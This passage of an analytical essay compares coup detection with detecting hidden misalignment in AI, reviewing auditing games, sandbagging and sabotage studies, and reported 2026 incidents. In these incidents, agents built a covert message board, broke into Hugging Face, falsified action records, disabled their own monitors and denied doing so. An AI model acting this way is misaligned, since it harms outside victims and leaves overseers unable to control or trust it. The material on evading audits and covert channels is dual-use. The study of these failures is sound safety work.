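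Modern plotters usually need more than four people, because they have to control or neutralise the units that could stop them. Luttwak's *Coup d'État* treats recruitment as a central dilemma, because plotters gain strength with each officer who joins but risk being reported by any officer they approach.

A simple model shows how quickly the risk grows. If each of N members has a chance p of informing in any month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one has informed within t months is

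1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

Suppose p is 1%, a figure invented for the example:

| Members | Exposed within one month | Exposed within six months | Time until exposure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 26% | 14 months |
| 30 | 26% | 84% | 2.3 months |

Leaks tend to remove the plots that are easiest to detect. Suppose there are equally many large and small plots, and all need six months of preparation. About 16% of the large ones and 74% of the small ones would survive, so small plots would make up 82% of those that reach the day of the coup. Small plots also leave fewer messages and meetings for anyone to notice. Acting quickly also reduces the risk of exposure, to only about 0.3% for five people who act within two days. Tchiani's plot may have been roughly like this.

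The real risk of exposure is unlikely to be constant over time or independent between plotters. An officer who suspects that someone else is about to talk has a reason to talk first, as Nigeria's informer may have done. The risk may also be highest when plotters approach a new recruit. If each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, approaching 30 people has a 79% chance of exposing it, however quickly the plotters do it.

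The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate a leak rate from real secrets in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). His formula for the chance of exposure within t years, where p is now a yearly rate, is

1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes's model, given the same inputs, puts the chance of a leak somewhat lower than the model above (79% instead of 84% for the plot of 30), because it counts several leaks in the same period as one. Grimes estimated the leak rate from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He used a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year, a low estimate meant to favour the conspirators.

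In the original paper, the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time as members of the group died, which is impossible. Grimes published a correction later that year. Critics on PubPeer also objected that he had left out secrets that people successfully kept, which would make his rate too high. They cited Britain's wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, whose staff kept its secret for about three decades. The general objection is sound, but that example alone is weak evidence against his formula, which gives a secret shared by 10,000 people about a 30% chance of lasting 30 years. On the other hand, Grimes counted the surveillance agency's whole staff, many of whom probably did not know the secret, and this would make his rate too low.

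At Grimes's rate, a coup plot of 30 people would have a 1 in 17,000 chance of exposure within six months. If that were right, governments would almost never learn of a plot from its members, yet informers revealed the plots in Nigeria and Turkey. The people in Grimes's cases worked for institutions that wanted the secret kept, and they could lose their careers by talking. Officers who know of a coup plot have the opposite incentive, since the government may reward them for talking and prosecute them for staying silent. There appears to be no published estimate of the leak rate for coups, and one based only on exposed plots would have the same bias as Grimes's.

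### How much better data could help

A plot that already exists leaves evidence that someone with a good informer can find, though a statistical model using yearly figures cannot. But rulers try to stop the coups they foresee, which limits how well anyone who knows no more than the ruler can predict a coup. That includes everyone who relies on public data, and better public forecasts would not remove the limit. If a president read a reliable warning of a March coup, he would act in February, and the forecast would then look wrong. The limit does not apply to people who know more than the ruler or whose warnings he ignores.

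Forecasters could measure hidden discontent better if officers answered surveys honestly, but few would. Kuran's example suggests that forecasts would still have large errors even with good surveys, because one person's threshold can decide the outcome. Coordination sets the firmest limit, because some of the beliefs that decide whether a coup succeeds form only after it has begun and can't appear in earlier data. This limits forecasts of successful coups more than forecasts of attempts.

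How far ahead anyone could predict a coup attempt depends on when the plotters decide to make it. In Niger, Tchiani may have decided two days before he acted, so a forecast made a month earlier could at best have identified a dangerous situation. President Yoon of South Korea allegedly prepared for more than a year, so someone with access to his conversations could have given a much earlier warning. The IMF team's view that triggers are close to random fits Niger better than South Korea. Nobody seems to have counted how many coups resemble each case, so it is unclear how much forecasts of timing could improve.

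## How often hidden misalignment in AI systems has been found

Nobody knows what share of coup plots governments detect, because nobody can count the plots that went unnoticed. AI safety researchers can avoid this problem in experiments called auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit. A second group, which doesn't know what the first group planted, carries out an alignment audit, a structured search for hidden aims and behaviours. The first group can then tell exactly what the auditors missed. Auditors in these games have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the planted aims and habits.

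Outside experiments, the recorded cases are unauthorised actions by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves), mostly from 2026. The companies running the agents often discovered these actions weeks or months later.

### Searching for a planted aim

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described a game in which four teams examined a model trained to do reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. That is a recall of 75%, but all four teams were looking for the same secret in the same model. The game also included no benign models, so it did not measure false alarms.

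The AI company Anthropic then tried to automate the work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three AI agents that audit other models:

- **An investigator** played the same game as the human teams. A single run found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.
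- **An evaluation builder** wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- **A red-teaming agent** held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review many suspicious transcripts to pick them out.

The second agent did so much better than the first largely because it had information about what to look for. Combining runs helped less than one might expect. Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so with many runs the right answer should usually have been among the findings. Either the investigators kept making the same mistakes, or the system failed to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Anthropic reports that single investigators tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

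The investigator's most important tools were a search engine for the model's training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations. An outsider who can only chat with a model has neither. Anthropic also used this game to develop the investigator, so the 13% and 42% have the same weakness as a backtest and might be lower on a new model.

### Models that underperform on purpose

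A model is sandbagging if it hides how capable it is, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which allowed the researchers to prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign, though the red team could give them odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors.

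In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models, for a recall of 50% and a precision of 25%.

In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Labelling every model a sandbagger would also have got two right, and labelling none would have got three right.

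The one encouraging result from the second phase was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Developers who only want to know how capable a model is can still train it this way without deciding whether it was sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend doing so for now.

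They also warn that ten models (including five from an easier trial game) and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. Their red team was trying to win, so the game is a good test of what a malicious developer could do, but it may be too hard a test for sandbagging that arises by accident.

### Models that sabotage openly

Anthropic got a much better result with models that were easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test transcripts from the saboteurs and two benign models. A researcher who normally helps with Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were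 saboteurs.

He classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Someone guessing at random would get all five right 1 time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a 25% chance of flagging neither of these two.

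The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs without the researcher's help. It nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues point out that all the models in the game, including the benign ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. With less background misbehaviour, the automated auditor would have caught all three.

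### AuditBench

The largest of these experiments is AuditBench, a set of 56 models published in February 2026. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four ways, by combining two methods of teaching it with two methods of training the model not to confess. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

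The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. This tool uses a second AI model to write many different texts for the target model to continue, which can bring out things that don't come up in conversation.

The averages hide large differences:

- The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the overall average implies a success rate of only about 31%.
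- On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.
- Plain chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

Plain chat often missed some behaviours, including those that appear only in particular situations, such as the loyalty to Russia. These situational behaviours are closer than flattery to what people worry about.

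AuditBench has no benign models, so it provides no false-positive rate, but the ten guesses give some idea of precision. If each successful run contained one correct guess, only about 6% of guesses were correct even with the best tool. The true figure may be higher, because some "wrong" guesses may describe real quirks the original model already had. Some tools also produced false evidence. In their summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues note that a technique meant to make models more honest sometimes made them report misalignment they did not have. With this technique, the investigator succeeded in only 22.3% of runs, well below its rate with plain chat.

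| Experiment | Hidden problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | No benign models |
| Anthropic, automated investigator | In 13% of single runs, 42% when combined | Not stated |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 benign models |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 benign models |
| Treutlein and colleagues, automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 | Not stated |
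| Sheshadri and colleagues, automated investigator | In 35.5% of runs, 58.0% with the best tool | No benign models |

In the two experiments with benign models, auditors flagged every benign model in one and none in the other. The red team was trying to fool the auditors in only one of the experiments, so neither result gives a false-alarm rate for audits in general.

It is also unclear whether planted problems are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs may be easier, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it, whereas a problem that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. But a model trained to sandbag can do so without reasoning about it, which leaves auditors no incriminating reasoning to read. Taylor and colleagues think a model that works out its own strategy could therefore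 be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to what the auditors do. The agents that misbehaved in 2026 often wrote down exactly what they were doing, which suggests at least some natural problems are easy to find if someone looks.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

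- **Around 26 May.** An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, and resumed its cyber tests two days later.
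- **11–13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- **19 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its own systems.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began. By then the attack had been over for a week, and the victim, Hugging Face, had already announced it. An alert about different activity led OpenAI to the discovery, but Hugging Face's investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so the link would probably have emerged anyway.

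The earlier signs were quite specific. By 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders knew which test was involved and that its agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. It does not say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which partly determines how bad a mistake this was.

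One condition that encouraged the behaviour was also visible in advance. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and no model had solved 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The unsolved tasks could have supported a risk warning, but not a prediction of who the agents would attack.

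OpenAI says that the automatic reviewer in its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This estimate of recall comes only from a backtest, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the same reviewer flags harmless work, so its precision can't be judged.

### Incidents discovered months later

OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026, starting with six cases, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). That month it also disclosed that agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites (*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Global News, 2026). The Australian government was investigating an agent that had written files to one of its internal servers, according to *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government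 Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026).

Four more reports followed in October, all about incidents in June. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian article that draws partly on Forlini's reporting, describes the two critical incidents. In one, an agent looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. In the other, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it.

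The known discovery times are:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Agent opened non-public Medicare files | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Agent paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | 10 to 14 weeks |

Anthropic's record includes long delays too, at least before the public heard. In July, it disclosed breaches that dated back to April.

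By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Agents did not necessarily behave worse in those months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching old records of its agents' work with better methods, which explains many of the long delays between an incident and its discovery. Recent incidents will also seem to have short delays, because any that take months to find are not on the list yet.

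The list can't be used to calculate recall, since nobody knows how many incidents are still undiscovered, or precision, since it leaves out investigations that found nothing wrong.

Automated checks often failed at the time. In the hospital data case, another AI model graded the agent's work but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. According to Financiarul, it marked some of the answers as correct.

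In two newer cases, OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October, one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. Another removed a monitor from a program it was copying and then told the user that it had not, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. NDTV dates the second event to 6 October, but The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says only that OpenAI discovered it that day, so it is unclear how long the discovery took.

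Tests sometimes reveal problems before any harm occurs. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because of internal tests. In August, the UK AISI found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in its tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Such successes, like foiled plots, are hard to score because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can say how much harm the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra prevented, since the model was never released.

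### Whether the agents had hidden aims

These incidents involved unauthorised actions, but none proves hidden misalignment, which requires a hidden aim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass the test they had been given. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned and describes it as reward hacking.

Three outside researchers reached a similar view after six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

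Many of the agents also considered tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked contained some false records of actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the discrepancy matters because incident investigators depend on those records. Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to tamper, their target was the automatic scorer, not a human.

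The cause may also lie in how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI found cases in which a model was rewarded for cheating during training, which makes further cheating more likely. A habit learned this way can be dangerous even if it serves no larger aim.

Some other incidents look more like concealment from people. The agent that downloaded the 147,451 rows did not tell the evaluators what it had done, and the agent that removed its monitor denied doing so. But a false statement about one task is weak evidence of a lasting aim. Both agents that interfered with monitoring had treated routine coding instructions as permission. OpenAI says it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation" and is trying to determine whether the models were overzealous or have a tendency to evade monitoring.

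The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had less time and a narrower task, which did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response.

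### Models that recognise tests

An audit can also fail because the model detects that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Treutlein and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own successful audit, since they did not train their saboteur models to notice tests. Even so, one model's written reasoning included the question of whether a request to release a model without permission was "real or a test", and the model then refused the request. The refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour, but the reasoning also stated that the model's goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

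A clean audit result is much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 80% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If such models usually recognise the test and the audit catches only 10% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. An auditor who sees only the clean result cannot tell which catch rate applies.

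Knowing about a test does not always make a model behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated because they knew they were being scored. Behaviour can also depend heavily on the setting. In OpenAI's later experiments, models taking ExploitGym could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software of the company's commercial products. A result from one setting can therefore overstate or understate the risk in another.

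Researchers are trying to make audits harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how easily one can distinguish audit transcripts from real use. It also describes an attempt to improve this rate by giving the automated auditor resources from real deployments. A good score means recognition is less likely, but it does not show whether a particular model recognised a particular test.

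## How far the coup record can serve as a baseline for AI

AI auditors rarely know how often their methods would catch a real hidden aim. Coup forecasters have scored their predictions for over a decade, so their results are a possible baseline. A few writers have compared how easy it would be to detect a human takeover and an AI takeover, but they didn't use those scores.

### Existing comparisons

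Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson writes that this danger and a takeover by AI itself have "pretty similar threat models". Many of the same defences apply to both, including alignment audits, monitoring of AI systems, and security against insiders who might tamper with training. Their main detection concern is secret loyalty, an AI's hidden disposition to serve one person or organisation. They think it could be very hard to find, especially if the AI project is far ahead of the bodies that oversee it. They use the history of coups to argue that a few battalions can be enough to seize power, but not to estimate how often people predict coups in advance.

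*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) is mainly about which outcome would be worse, and Davidson leans towards human takeover. Critics have mostly focused on the same question. One commenter on the LessWrong version recalls that earlier discussions had reached the opposite conclusion. How bad a takeover would be has little bearing on how easy it would be to detect, but Davidson does make one point about detection, which is that developers can watch an AI's actions, and even its thinking, much more closely than society can watch a person's. He concedes that this may be hard with superhuman AI.

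The most direct comparison is by Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. A human sleeper agent can plan silently, keep private notes and leave messages at dead drops. Banerjee compares an AI whose written reasoning is monitored to a sleeper agent who permanently wears an EEG, which records brain activity, while a team watches for anything suspicious. He also argues that a loyalty planted by a person would be easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by itself in training:

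- Defenders can run the attacker's procedure themselves and learn what traces it leaves, though Banerjee calls this only a possibility.
- The attacker will probably use an AI researcher to do the work and has to give it instructions, so defenders can monitor those chats.
- Other companies' models probably don't have the same loyalty and can check the suspect model's work.
- Catching the attacker makes it much harder for that person to try again.
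- There are few people a model might plausibly serve. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if one includes every insider with access to training.

But an attacker who knows how the auditors work can keep adjusting a model until it passes, while ordinary training is not guided by knowledge of the audits, as *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* points out. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, says researchers can already train secret loyalties that evade black-box auditing, in which auditors see only a model's outputs. Banerjee's claim that planted loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against therefore seems too strong for audits. He is more convincing on watching and deterring the people involved, which is also how governments try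 to stop human plotters.

None of these works uses the accuracy of coup forecasts as evidence about AI, and nobody else appears to have done so. The comparison below is therefore original, and critics have not had a chance to test it.

### Which questions correspond

| Question about coups | Record | Nearest question about AI | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries are at risk? | AUC-ROC of about 0.8 to 0.9 in backtests | Under which conditions is a model likely to be misaligned? | No comparable scores |
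| Is there a plot in this army? | Recall unknown | Does this model have a hidden aim? | Auditors found 13% to 100% of planted aims and habits |
| When will the coup come? | Poor | When would a misaligned model act? | No comparable scores |

The high AUC-ROC values for coups are relevant only to the first row. They show that income, past coups and similar facts can be used to distinguish high-risk countries such as Niger from low-risk ones such as Norway. Ulfelder's 2012 list ranked Niger first, but it contained no information about General Tchiani. The equivalent for AI would be a ranking of models by, for example, how often training had rewarded them for cheating. A developer could use the ranking to decide which models to audit first, but not to learn what the audits would find.

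Even the first row may not carry over well. Coup models can rank countries because countries differ so much, and about half of them have had no coup since 1950. Banerjee argues that misalignment may not vary like this between companies, because they will all fail if alignment is extremely hard and all succeed if it is trivial. Ranking companies would help only if the difficulty were in between, so that some solved the problem and others didn't.

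The timing of an AI power grab could be easier to predict than that of a coup. Banerjee expects a secretly loyal AI to behave well until it has enough leverage to succeed. When it acts would then depend on its abilities and access, which developers partly control, rather than on something nobody controls, such as a general's anger.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a reason for caution, although the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not seize power. Wijk and colleagues found that once one agent had shown it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the message board who took part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. This looks a little like soldiers joining the side they expect to win. A forecaster who knew only the agents' instructions and abilities could not have predicted the hour when one of them would discover this.

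### No completed takeover to learn from

Researchers can test a coup model on hundreds of recorded attempts. No AI has ever taken over a country, so forecasters of an AI takeover have no base rate to start from and no cases to test their forecasts on.

The absence of AI takeover attempts is only weakly reassuring. If 100 models had been able to take over and none had tried, the true rate of attempts would probably be below about 3%. But if no model has been able to, the absence of attempts is no evidence of what a more capable model would do.

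Smaller AI incidents provide some evidence. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. Her impression is informed, but there is no way to check the percentage. Coup researchers can test whether mutinies are a warning sign by counting how many led to coups, but nobody can test AI incidents this way until a takeover has happened.

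Auditing games help measure recall, but they cannot show how common hidden aims are in models where nobody planted any. Their results may also go out of date quickly. The Political Instability Task Force's model became less accurate over a decade or two, and companies now replace their leading AI models within months.

### Whether copies of a model would inform

Each extra member makes a human plot more likely to leak, at least if the members decide independently whether to talk. Copies of one AI model have the same training and may reason similarly. If they always made the same decision, a plot of 700 copies would be no more likely to leak than a plot of one copy.

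The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far on how copies of a model behave, though it involved more than one model. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They expected the research to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers". At most about 50 did not join, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

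At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer based on the investigators' data, counts at least 20 agents that asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. It quotes three that considered warning humans, but says the investigators looked for evidence that any agent had tried to and found none.

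If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had independently had a 1% chance of reporting what was going on, the chance of no report at all would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either the true rate was much lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions were far from independent, or both. The silence is weaker evidence about their willingness to report if, unlike an army officer who wants to expose a plot, they had no obvious way to reach a person who could act on it.

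The agents' incentives also differed from an officer's. The informer in Nigeria reportedly feared prosecution if he stayed silent. On the message board, many agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing the test by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have. Other agents, acting as recruiters, used this belief to persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own work but would help the group. According to Mother Jones, one agent wrote "We should obey collective".

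Copies do not always coordinate, however. Agents complained that others had overwritten their files or ignored requests to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Such distrust can break up a human conspiracy, and developers could try to exploit it by promising to reward any model that reports the others. It is unclear whether a model would believe the promise.

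Models from other companies might be better informers. Banerjee proposes having different companies' models check each other's work, though he thinks this would work less well against misalignment, because the checkers might be misaligned too. It would also fail if one company pulled so far ahead that no other company's models could check its models' work, which Banerjee considers more likely than not.

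Future human coups could also lack informers. Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader with advanced AI could develop weapons without workers who might expose him, and replace soldiers with machines that obey only him. Past plots that informers exposed would then be a poor guide to human takeovers as well.

### Reading an AI's reasoning

Informers matter less when developers can read AI agents' messages and reasoning. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and often stated plainly how they planned to cheat. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions but apparently not the record of their reasoning. No security service has this kind of access to its own officers. Developers can also run the same test on a model thousands of times, which is impossible with a coup such as the one in Niger in July 2023.

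Banerjee's EEG comparison works only if developers also close every unmonitored channel, which he thinks they can do. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but the agents built the message board out of directory names in a shared store of software packages.

Someone also has to read what the monitors collect. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have AI agents do much of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred", as Mother Jones reports.

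Even without any deception, the AI agents' search missed some falsified actions. It found them in 96 transcripts but not in the transcript of the agent that had founded the message board, so Wijk and colleagues expect the true number to be somewhat higher.

### Why the base rate matters as much as the test

Suppose an audit catches 80% of models that have a hidden aim and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't. These error rates are almost the same as those of the imaginary list of 32 risky countries, but nobody has shown that a real audit achieves them.

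If 1% of models have a hidden aim, then 10 out of every 1,000 do. The audit flags 8 of these and 198 of the others, so a flagged model has about a 4% chance of having a hidden aim. If 10% of models have one, the audit flags 80 of them and 180 of the others, and the chance is about 31%. The same alarm from the same audit therefore means very different things:

| Chance before the audit | After an alarm | After a clean result |
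|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, where a chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

odds after an alarm = odds before × recall / false-positive rate

Here the audit catches 80% of hidden aims and wrongly flags 20% of harmless models, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by 4 (80% / 20%). The audit misses the other 20% of hidden aims and clears the other 80% of harmless models, so a clean result cuts the odds to a quarter of their previous value (20% / 80%).

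The starting odds and the quality of the test have equal weight in this formula. If 1% of models have hidden aims, cutting the audit's false-positive rate from 20% to 2% would raise the chance that a flagged model has them from 4% to 29%. If 10% of models have hidden aims, the chance is 31% even without that improvement. A developer who doesn't know whether the base rate is 1% or 10% is about as badly off as one who doesn't know whether the false-positive rate is 2% or 20%.

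Repeating the test helps if its errors are independent. Two alarms then multiply the odds by 16, which raises a 1% probability to about 14%, and three raise it to 39%. But if a harmless quirk in the model triggered the first alarm, it will probably trigger the others too, so repeating the test adds little evidence.

Coup forecasters know their base rate to within a factor of about three (between 1.2% and 4% of country-years, depending on the period). No comparable base rate exists for hidden aims in AI. One commenter on Davidson's post about *AI-Enabled Coups* thinks that most people who have thought a lot about AI risk put the chance of an AI takeover above 10%. Even if that is right, the 10% figure is a forecast about the whole future of AI, not an estimate of how many of today's models have hidden aims.

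In principle, auditors could estimate the base rate from the share of models they flag. With the error rates above, they would flag 20.6% of models if the base rate were 1% and 26% if it were 10%. To tell these two base rates apart reliably, they would need to audit roughly 400 to 700 models that aren't copies or close relatives of each other.

Auditors would also need to know their false-positive rate precisely. If it were 25% instead of 20%, flagging 26% of models would imply a base rate of just under 2%, not 10%. To measure the rate that precisely, they would have to test hundreds of models known to be harmless. The two auditing games that included such models had five between them, not counting a trial round.
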